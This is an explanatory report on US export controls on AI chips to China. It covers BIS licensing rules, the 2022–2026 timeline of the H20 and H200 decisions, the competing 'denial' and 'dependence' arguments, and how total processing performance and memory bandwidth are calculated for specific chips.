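# Winning the AI race while selling AI chips to China: is US strategy coherent?

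## How the United States controls AI chip exports

The United States uses export licences to regulate foreign sales of AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. Since October 2022 it has used them chiefly to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China, but since the summer of 2025 it has also used them to let some of those chips in. The Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled *Winning the AI Race* in July 2025. Five months later, President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) ranks the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip at the time.

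In November 2026, a House of Representatives committee said that the government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, and that some of the buyers were on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies (CNA, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that smugglers were also moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

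Policymakers in Washington disagree about whether these policies fit together. Advocates of selling argue that sales keep American firms competitive and Chinese buyers reliant on them. Opponents answer that the chips fill a gap China cannot yet fill itself. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes both positions without endorsing either. The dispute involves protecting American companies' revenue, protecting national security, and keeping rivals from building frontier models (the most capable AI models of their day), and a single licence decision can help one of these aims while hurting another.

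### What an AI chip does

An AI chip performs enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time, which makes it better suited to AI than a traditional processor, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs huge quantities of text or other data through it, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Running the finished model, called inference, leaves the weights unchanged, and the chip combines them with a user's request to compute an answer. Training is one long, concentrated job, while inference consists of many short jobs whose total grows with the number of users. Both use compute, the computing power a developer has available.

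AI chips have to work in large groups to train the largest models. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, set the threshold for controlling the weights of unpublished models at more than 10^26 computational operations in training. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100, would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold. A hundred thousand of them running without pause would need less than twelve days.

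Chips that share a training job must constantly exchange partial results, and much of the engineering goes into reducing the time they spend waiting for one another. The speed of the links between chips therefore matters as well as the speed of each chip. After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 in 2022, the company sold China a version called the A800, with the link speed cut from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a related chip, the H800, for its language model.

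Slow memory also leaves processors idle while they wait for data, which is expensive when each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a December 2024 think-tank analysis, explains that all advanced AI chips therefore come packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which by one industry estimate makes up roughly half of an Nvidia AI chip's manufacturing cost. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the world's HBM supply.

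The rest of the supply chain is nearly as concentrated. Nvidia and its American rival AMD design chips and pay others to make them, above all the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office, notes that a single production step can depend on a handful of suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan. The most advanced factories print circuits using extreme ultraviolet light machines, which China cannot buy. This concentration gives the United States its leverage. Washington controls chipmaking equipment separately from chips because refusing China the chips would achieve little if it could buy the machines to make them.

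That leverage is weakening. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, already makes AI chips for Huawei by passing wafers repeatedly through an older generation of printing machine. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from AEI, another Washington think tank, forecasts that China's several hundred older machines will be able to print millions of high-end chip dies in 2026. AEI is arguing for tighter equipment controls, and its figure is for printing capacity. To become an AI chip, a die must also be packaged with fast memory, which China struggles to make.

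### From a listed chip to a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch its current authority over AI chip exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that authority through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. These regulations would apply to an American company shipping a server full of AI chips to a cloud provider in Shanghai.

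The company first looks up its product in the Commerce Control List, where BIS gives each controlled product a classification number and a technical description. AI chips above certain performance limits fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates from a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. A chip below the limits can generally be exported without a licence, which gives designers a reason to aim just below them, as they did with the A800.

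Whether an export needs a licence also depends on the destination and the customer. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. It had 24 members in late 2024, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For AI chips, BIS treats Macau the same way and considers where the buyer is headquartered, not just where the chips are delivered. CSIS gives the example of Huawei, which cannot lawfully buy advanced HBM either in China or through a subsidiary in Vietnam. The intended use can also trigger a licence requirement. In 2022, for instance, BIS began requiring licences for items bound for supercomputers in China.

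Politicians often speak of keeping chips from "adversaries", which in practice mainly means China, though the length of the D:5 list may suggest a broader target. GAO's auditors note that the 2022 chip rule mentions Russia but focuses primarily on China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, used the phrase "our foremost enemy" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

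Our exporter now needs a licence, so it applies to BIS. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State also review the application. An executive order gives BIS 90 days from registration to decide on the application or refer it to the president. If the agencies disagree, the case can go from an interagency Operating Committee to the chair of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the president.

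Reviewers assess each application under the policy that BIS has set for that kind of chip and buyer. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the licence unless the applicant supplies enough evidence to change their minds. Under case-by-case review, they judge the application on its facts, without leaning towards refusal. A presumption of denial leaves room for approvals, as BIS clarified in October 2023, although newspapers tend to call it a ban.

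An administration can change what China receives without removing any chips from the control list. On 13 January 2026 BIS moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions on exporters and buyers, but still required licences for them (Mayer Brown, 2026). The legal briefing *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) traces the change to Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025.

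BIS can also impose licence requirements by writing to companies directly, without publishing a rule. In May 2025 it told makers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell in China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. When BIS does publish rules, it has issued most of the big ones on chips as "interim final" rules, which take effect before the public has commented. It defends the practice as a way to stop buyers from stockpiling.

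Formally, the Commerce Department drafts the rules, and the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury review them. Justice also prosecutes criminal violations. Recent practice has differed. When BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to AI chips on 15 November, it credited the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, with writing it.

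### Named companies and foreign factories

Country-based controls leave many gaps, and BIS has two other tools. One is the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and people that the government judges to have acted against American security or foreign policy interests. Anyone shipping controlled goods to them needs a licence, and the requirement often extends to goods that would otherwise need none. A committee chaired by Commerce, with members from Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. Huawei and SMIC are both on it, and BIS added 140 entities in December 2024 alone.

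Companies on the list can still receive controlled exports if BIS licenses them. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, though the two companies may have bought less than the licences allowed. Companies can also get around the control by restructuring. Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, and Honor, which BIS did not list, then resumed partnerships with American suppliers. The control does not apply to companies that BIS has never listed, which as of September 2025 included Changxin Memory Technologies, the firm leading China's effort to make its own HBM.

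Most AI chips are made abroad. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States claim authority over a foreign-made product if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to stop TSMC from making chips designed by Huawei, citing TSMC's heavy reliance on American machines. BIS wrote new versions for advanced computing chips and supercomputers in October 2022. In December 2024 it extended the rule to HBM, so Samsung and SK Hynix, which use American equipment, also needed permission to sell advanced HBM to China.

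The United States claims more authority over foreign factories than almost any other government, but its rule depends on foreign companies obeying it. CSIS thinks the rule works mainly on firms in the United States and allied countries, which have a lot to lose in American courts, and expects little obedience from Chinese firms inside China. Even a company willing to obey may not know who its real customer is. Huawei, for example, used other design firms as go-betweens to have its Ascend AI chips made at TSMC.

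None of this settled how the controls apply when a Chinese company rents AI chips in a data centre outside China without taking possession of them. BIS's rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply data centres that give companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau a significant amount of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

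### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China in 2023, and it is much less powerful than the H200. The AI Diffusion Rule was the Biden administration's plan for a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues the first controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China | GAO |
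| 17 October 2023 | BIS tightens the controls to catch chips designed to fall just under the 2022 limits | Congressional Research Service |
| 2 December 2024 | BIS adds country-wide controls on HBM | CSIS |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | Congressional Research Service |
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20, which halts sales to China | Congressional Research Service |
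| 13 May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will abandon the AI Diffusion Rule | Congressional Research Service |
| July–August 2025 | The administration reverses itself and approves H20 sales to China | Congressional Research Service |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers | *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* |
| 13 January 2026 | BIS releases the rule that moves H200-class chips to case-by-case review | Mayer Brown |
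| 2026, over six months | The government approves sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China, by a House committee's count | CNA |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS's rule on remote access takes effect and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| 1 December 2026 | House lawmakers question Jensen Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours | Mollman and Feldman |
| 3 December 2026 | Huang testifies in public before the Senate Banking Committee | Mollman and Feldman |

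The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Companies and the public have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the November rule, which is already in force.

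## What officials mean by winning the AI race

Three weeks before BIS issued its first AI chip controls in October 2022, the White House changed its position on how far ahead of its rivals the United States needed to be. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a technology summit that earlier administrations had used a "sliding scale" and been content to stay a couple of generations ahead (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For technologies such as advanced processors and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

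Under a sliding scale, an official can approve the sale of a chip once American designers have moved far enough past it. If the aim is the largest possible lead, the chip's age doesn't settle the question, and the official has to ask whether the sale would help the rival at all. Sullivan also thought that controls could wear an enemy down, citing Russia, which had resorted to putting dishwasher chips in military equipment after the 2022 sanctions.

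Sullivan measured success by the distance between the United States and a rival. In July 2025 the Trump administration kept that measure and added another, the share of the world that runs on American AI. At the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls on the country to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". At the launch, he declared that America had started the AI race and was going to win it (w.media, *Trump expands AI exports, fast-tracks data center buildout under new blueprint*, 2025). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, was a little more specific in the White House (2025) announcement, saying he wanted America to remain the "dominant force" in AI and the world to keep running on American technology.

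Officials describe winning as keeping a lead, with no end point. Rubio told senators in June 2026 that the American lead "is not irreversible, it has to be sustained", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). A policy can therefore appear to strengthen the lead over one year but weaken it over ten, and much of the disagreement about chip sales is about which period to use.

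### Exports for allies, controls for adversaries

The AI Action Plan calls for selling American AI abroad while denying rivals access to it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, saw the plan as a shift from the Biden administration's reliance on restriction to promoting American technology overseas. The White House wanted American AI, from semiconductors to applications, to become the worldwide "gold standard" and wanted allies to build on it.

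The AI Action Plan also called for tighter export controls. According to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025), it proposed new measures to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and working with industry on using location features in AI chips to check that the chips are not in forbidden countries. A passage quoted in BusinessGhana's *Trump's AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China* combines the two aims, stating that the United States should turn its advantage into "an enduring global alliance" while stopping its adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

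On the day the White House released the plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14320 on AI exports, which made it American policy to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries" (Federal Register, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025). Under the order, groups of companies propose complete packages of chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for fields such as healthcare or farming to the Commerce Department. The companies must name their target countries and explain who will own and run the data centres. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance. Every proposal must comply with export controls. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) describes the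 intended customers as "allies and partners worldwide".

In principle, the US can both promote and restrict chip exports because the two policies apply to different countries. Washington helps Nvidia sell chips to friendly states, so their data centres don't need Huawei's, and keeps Nvidia's best chips from China. A legal briefing, *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025), summarises the plan's export controls as denying adversaries "the most advanced chips", which leaves room to sell them older ones.

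The H20 and H200 sales rely on that latitude, and their defenders apply the executive order's reasoning to China itself. This is a big step, because the reasoning is simpler for a friendly country. When its data centres depend on American chips, the United States gains a customer and China loses one. A Chinese AI company that depends on those chips is also a competitor in the AI race.

### The president and his secretaries in late 2026

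Trump's recent statements come closest to the old sliding scale. In a November CNBC interview, transcribed in *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), he called the "200s and older" chips that Nvidia may sell to China "semi-obsolete" and said that Blackwell, the newer generation, remained off limits. Nvidia's board had just reinstated Huang, who had resigned eleven days earlier over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Trump said that losing Huang's "brain power" would be a far bigger threat than anything in the scandal.

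A few days later he again ruled out Blackwell for China and said the chip put America ten years ahead of anyone, as Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026) reported. He had been less sure on CNBC, where he also suggested two, three or four years. The estimate matters because an older chip does much more to close a two-year gap than a ten-year one. On 4 December he told reporters that Nvidia was one of the reasons the United States led China in technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump'a göre Çin ile teknoloji yarışında önde olma nedenlerinden biri Nvidia* (2026). On this view, the national lead is largely Nvidia's, and a policy that damages the company also damages the country's position.

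Trump's Treasury and Commerce secretaries disagree in public. Croucher (2026), in *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*, describes Scott Bessent's camp at the Treasury as wanting to cut China off from advanced American technology and keep the advantage at home. On 13 November, Bessent accused Howard Lutnick at Commerce of failing to keep Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China (PBS News, *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*, 2026). But a week later, Bessent said that older chips needed no further restrictions because "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and the new rule had curtailed remote access (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). This position is much less strict than that of someone who wants the largest possible lead.

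Lutnick has given more than one reason for his position. When the administration approved the H20 in July 2025, he told CNBC that it was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that he wanted Chinese developers hooked on American technology. In November 2026 he warned colleagues in the Oval Office that acting against companies suspected of diverting chips "will start a trade war with China", according to officials cited in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026). The trade-war objection has little to do with who leads in AI, since it would count against a new control even if the control worked perfectly.

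### The denial argument

According to the denial argument, the United States wins by keeping advanced compute from China. It needs all of these claims to be true:

1. Developers need large amounts of compute to build and run frontier models.
2. Frontier models add to a country's power, and in China the gains reach the armed forces.
3. Chinese factories cannot make enough comparable chips to replace American ones.
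4. The United States and its allies can keep the chips, and the use of them over a network, out of Chinese hands.
5. The delay lasts long enough to matter.

The claim about the armed forces explains why many supporters distrust sales to approved civilian buyers. Sullivan later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China has "no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms", so that civilian breakthroughs pass straight to the security services. If he is right, licence conditions on who may use a chip offer little protection. The approved buyers include Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies.

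The best evidence for denial concerns manufacturing. China is short of advanced chip-printing machines and fast memory, so its own manufacturers may be unable to supply the chips it imports. The early effects of the equipment controls also supported denial. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the think tank CSIS, reported that the Chinese memory maker YMTC was laying off a tenth of its staff after the restrictions hit, and that SMIC had warned of delays at a new $7.6 billion plant because it was struggling to get key machines. The paper still called the idea that the United States and its allies could significantly slow China's chip industry "a hypothesis – nothing more".

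The need for compute is also open to challenge. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched leading American models for far less money. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* treats it as evidence that Chinese firms can work around shortages. But DeepSeek had trained its language model on Nvidia's H800 chips. Its success shows that good engineers need less compute than people thought, though it is much weaker evidence of what they could do without American chips.

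Some supporters of denial do not expect it to work for ever. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, spoke of a programme that would achieve much of its purpose in "five or six years". A temporary delay matters a great deal if AI speeds up AI research, because whoever is ahead during those years may extend their lead, but it matters little if progress is slower and rivals can copy advances.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) contrasts his position with that of Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Members of both parties in Congress share Amodei's view. *Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?* (Wilkins, 2026) names Brett Guthrie on the right and Ro Khanna on the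 left, and quotes Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, asking for a law to keep advanced AI technology from China.

Wilkins thinks "national security" in this debate mostly means protecting America's economic position from a competitor. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, says in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that frontier AI labs are urging Washington on because they want protection from competition. Anthropic does compete with Chinese developers, so Amodei has an interest in the outcome, as Huang does on the other side. These interests are a reason to check both men's premises, but they do not make either man wrong.

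### The dependence argument

The dependence argument starts from the same wish to stay ahead and recommends selling. Its claims are:

1. Chinese firms will buy American chips when Washington allows it.
2. Firms that buy them write their software for them and find it costly to switch.
3. Each order that goes to Nvidia is one that Huawei loses, with the income and experience it would have brought.
4. American firms spend the revenue on better chips.
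5. The chips on sale are too weak, or too few, for Chinese developers to catch up.

Huang has made this case for years. In 2025 he told investors that China's AI market was worth $50 billion but was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", and that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition only strengthened them abroad. In December 2026 he told House lawmakers that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry. Caputo and Curi report that he has largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick. David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto adviser, made a similar case for selling the H20 in July 2025, arguing that Huawei would otherwise have the Chinese market to itself and could use the income to compete in other countries.

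Huawei's history is the strongest support for the claim. The first Trump administration cut it off from American technology in 2019, and many observers expected it to decline permanently, but it found or built substitutes. The CSIS analysts note that by 2024 it was selling phones with advanced Chinese-made chips, and that its Pura 70 series used 33 components from Chinese suppliers and only five from elsewhere. They add that American and allied firms lost substantial revenue in China that had helped pay for research.

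Some of the growth that Huang blames on export controls would presumably have happened without them, though nobody knows how much. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014, five years before the action against Huawei and eight before the first AI chip controls. CSIS describes China as "doubling down" on an effort that already existed. Mueller, who thinks the controls are creating the rival that Washington fears, points out that Beijing has been steering its companies away from Nvidia. If Beijing keeps doing so, permission to sell will not create much dependence.

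Huang argued in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), written for the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He said America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to obtain more of them than any other country. He also defended open models, which anyone can download and modify, as important to American innovation and useful for safety research. He put national security first and promised that Nvidia would comply with whatever policy the government chose.

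The principle about infrastructure is a reason to sell widely, and the one about American access limits sales only loosely. If American buyers received each new chip a month before Chinese buyers and ended up with slightly more of them, that would satisfy Huang's condition but not Sullivan's. Huang accepts that national security requires some limits on sales, but he does not specify them in his written principles.

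### Which Chinese companies does a sale affect?

Supporters of denying China advanced chips and supporters of keeping it dependent on American ones both say they want to slow China down, but the first group is thinking of its AI developers and the second of its chipmakers. When Nvidia sells an H200 to Tencent, Tencent gains compute, which worries the first group, and Huawei may lose an order, which the second group wants. The size of each effect depends largely on whether Chinese chipmakers are short of customers or factory capacity.

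Suppose Chinese buyers want 100 units of compute and domestic chipmakers can produce 40. If Nvidia sells China 50 units, the domestic firms still sell all 40 of theirs, and China's total supply rises from 40 to 90. Now suppose domestic chipmakers could produce 90. If buyers prefer Nvidia, the same sale cuts domestic firms' orders from 90 to 50, while China's total rises only from 90 to 100. The numbers are invented, but they show why people disagree about the same sale. Supporters of denial believe China is in the first situation, while supporters of dependence believe it is in the second or soon will be.

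Even when Chinese factories are full, selling chips to China could help keep it dependent on American suppliers, because a Chinese chipmaker that expects to lose orders to Nvidia may not build more factories. This argument is weaker where the state pays for the factory. Beijing launched a third round of the Big Fund in May 2024, worth $47 billion by Mueller's figure, and a government that wants independence from American suppliers may keep spending even if its chipmakers lack orders.

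### Selling one generation behind

Many officials combine the two arguments. Trump's position is that China may have chips a generation old while Blackwell stays at home. Selling the older chips is supposed to keep Chinese buyers on American products, and the generation gap to keep them behind.

If this is the rule, the ceiling on chip sales to China rises whenever Nvidia releases something better. Trump's reason for selling the H200 is that it is obsolete. In November 2026 he said that Huang had two new chips coming that would make Blackwell obsolete, but in the same remarks he said that Blackwell should be protected. If obsolescence is enough reason to sell one chip, officials will need some other reason to refuse the next. The ceiling has already risen once, from the H20 to the H200 in five months.

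A "one generation behind" rule also doesn't limit how many chips China can buy, and its effect depends largely on that number. Chinese buyers with enough older chips can make up for some of the difference by using more electricity and engineering work. The Commerce Department approved about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. So officials were limiting quantity as well as quality. The White House had also made sales conditional on adequate supply in the United States.

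Other mixed positions draw the line elsewhere. Rubio has called controls on chipmaking equipment crucial to keeping the American edge. The CSIS analysts accept that the most advanced chips should stay out of China, but they see controls as a short-term measure and would put more public money into American research and training. They also think equipment is easier to police than chips, because the machines are heavy, difficult to install and made in small numbers, while a chip is small enough to hide.

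### What each argument predicts

The two arguments make different forecasts about Chinese companies, although some of the forecasts overlap.

| What to watch | If dependence works | If denial works |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese buyers | They buy the American chips that Washington allows, and keep coming back | They want many more American chips than they can get, and look for ways around the rules |
| Chinese chipmakers | Huawei and its domestic rivals lose orders and expand more slowly | They can sell everything they make, and cannot make enough |
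| Chinese software | Developers go on writing for Nvidia's chips | Developers put their effort into saving compute |
| Chinese AI models | They stay behind even though China is buying chips | They lag because compute is scarce |

Heavy Chinese buying of American chips fits both arguments. Huang can cite it as dependence, and Amodei can cite it as proof that China lacks something it badly needs. A steady gap between American and Chinese models also fits both, since both sides predict one. Huawei's orders are more informative, particularly when its customers can freely buy American chips.

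The dependence argument fails most clearly if Chinese firms use the American chips they buy to close the gap in models while Huawei grows just as fast. It also fails, with less harm to the US, if Chinese firms decline to buy. The denial argument fails if Chinese factories replace the missing chips within a few years, or if smuggling and rented data centres supply enough compute to prevent a shortage. Both arguments could also be partly right, with controls slowing Chinese AI developers for now and strengthening Chinese chipmakers later. The choice would then depend on how much weight to give the next few years.

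### Four questions for judging coherence

A government can pursue several goals at once without contradicting itself. Whether American chip policy is coherent depends on how it handles conflicts between its goals, and four questions help to judge that.

Whether the government has ranked its goals matters when they conflict. For example, a licence for Tencent earns money for Nvidia but gives compute to a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and a ranking would help officials decide which matters more. Putting "national security first" is not enough, because supporters and opponents of chip sales both claim that their policy serves national security. A useful ranking would settle whether keeping compute scarce for Chinese AI developers now matters more than keeping Chinese chipmakers weak over the next decade, and where American revenue and good trade relations with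 Beijing rank relative to these goals.

Each rule should serve one of the ranked goals, and it should be possible to explain how. This is easy for a limit on chip performance, which slows a buyer down. It is harder for Washington's 25 per cent charge on H200 sales, which raises money but does not make the chips any less useful to the company that receives them.

The policies also have to work together. Controls on chipmaking equipment fit both the case for selling chips to China and the case against it, because a China that cannot make its own chips has less compute if Washington refuses to sell and needs Nvidia more if it agrees. The worst combination would be to block chip sales but allow equipment sales, since Huawei would gain both the customers and the means to supply them. Some pairs are harder to classify, such as the January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales and the November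 rule on remote access. Bessent defends this pair by saying that China may have older chips but may not rent the newest. That is consistent with keeping China a generation behind, but much less so with keeping its compute scarce.

A final question is whether a policy lasts long enough for other people to rely on it. This matters most for the argument that the United States should keep China dependent on American chips, because a Chinese company choosing a chip is also choosing the software its engineers will use for years. Chinese companies have seen Washington halt H20 sales and then allow them again within months. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China even though it held approvals. CSIS had already concluded, after the 2023 controls, that Chinese perceptions of America as a reliable supplier had changed and that trade was unlikely to return to its old pattern. Dependence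 is an awkward source of leverage because the leverage comes from being able to cut off supply, and each cutoff gives buyers another reason to find a different supplier. A policy of denying China technology also has to last. Dutch and Japanese equipment makers give up Chinese sales partly at Washington's urging, and their governments will want to know that the United States will not start selling in their place.

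## How much computing power a chip sale transfers

Trump defends selling H200s to China by pointing to the chip's age. BIS's rules classify chips by speed, and by that measure the H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20, the chip Chinese firms could buy before. The effect of a sale also depends on how many chips China receives and how much compute it already has. Nvidia can count the chips it ships, but nobody publishes a total for China's compute. Some of that compute arrived illegally, so researchers estimate the total from indictments, satellite photographs and production figures.

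### Total processing performance

BIS calculates total processing performance (TPP) with a short formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Training or running a model consists mostly of such calculations. Chip companies count each one as two operations, which is why the TPP formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of bits used to store each number, such as 16, 8 or 4. Shorter formats are less precise but faster. If a chip runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, its TPP stays the same. If TPP differs between formats, BIS uses the highest value.

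Nvidia advertises the H200 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, but that assumes the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zeros. BIS makes no allowance for the shortcut. The speed that counts is therefore 989.5 trillion, and 989.5 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The same calculation, from the specifications that Nvidia and AMD publish, gives these results for four chips:

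| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | Bit length | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 | 16 | 20,918 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

The B200's score depends on how much power it draws, and the version in Nvidia's largest systems reaches about 40,000.

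BIS added another measure, performance density, in October 2023. It is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres, and it stops designers from getting round the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a designer split an H100, which has about the same TPP as an H200, into four. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the 4,800 at which BIS controls an AI chip of any size, and a buyer could wire the four back together. But each would still have a density of about 19, the same as the whole chip. BIS controls any chip with a density of 5.92 or more once its TPP reaches 1,600, so all four would still be controlled.

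A designer who wants a lower density has to leave silicon idle. The H20, a cut-down H100 with a density of about 2.9, uses about as much silicon as the H100 but delivers 15 per cent of the processing.

### Why memory bandwidth matters

TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from memory. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model, because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every token.

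A model with 70 billion weights stored in 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole model about 57 times a second. An H200 can do so about 69 times a second, and the H100, which BIS has kept out of China since 2022, only about 48. The H20 is therefore faster than the H100 at answering a single user, even though the H100 has nearly seven times the TPP.

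Data centres usually handle many requests together and read the weights once for all of them, which makes processing speed matter again. It also matters when a model reads a long document, and throughout training. The H200's advantage over the H20 therefore ranges from about 1.2 times, where memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, to 6.7 times, where processing speed is.

ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed restricting the H20, described the chip's specifications as comparable to the H100's. That is fair for memory but badly wrong for processing power.

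### Chips designed around the rules

BIS's first limit, in October 2022, covered only chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a link speed between chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia therefore only had to slow the links to make a version the limit didn't cover, the A800, and it adapted the newer H100 in a similar way to make the H800.

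In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with thresholds for TPP and performance density, which restricted both chips. The following month Nvidia announced three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS required a licence for a chip of the H20's density if its TPP was 2,400 or higher, and the H20's TPP is 2,368.

Nvidia designed the H20 with less processing power, which BIS measured, and more memory bandwidth, which BIS did not measure. The chip came packaged with HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that BIS restricted separately in December 2024. Chinese firms could still get HBM3 after that by buying H20s.

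In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, and that officials were worried about Chinese supercomputers. BIS was now using a measure that was not in the published limits. China had already imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute.

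Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss from the new requirement. ITIF argued that Washington had gone too far in restricting a chip designed to comply with US rules, and that each such step left openings for Chinese competitors. Nvidia had kept to the limits BIS published, but those limits were a poor guide to how useful the chip would be for running models. BIS could have corrected them openly instead of by letter.

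The Congressional Research Service reports that Nvidia responded by planning the B30, a chip based on the Blackwell generation that uses GDDR7, a slower kind of memory, in place of HBM. By August 2025 the administration had approved the H20 again. Nvidia also proposed the B30A, a stronger Blackwell chip for China, but Washington has not allowed it.

### The limits of January 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security set limits that existing American chips could meet. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of a chip bound for China if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

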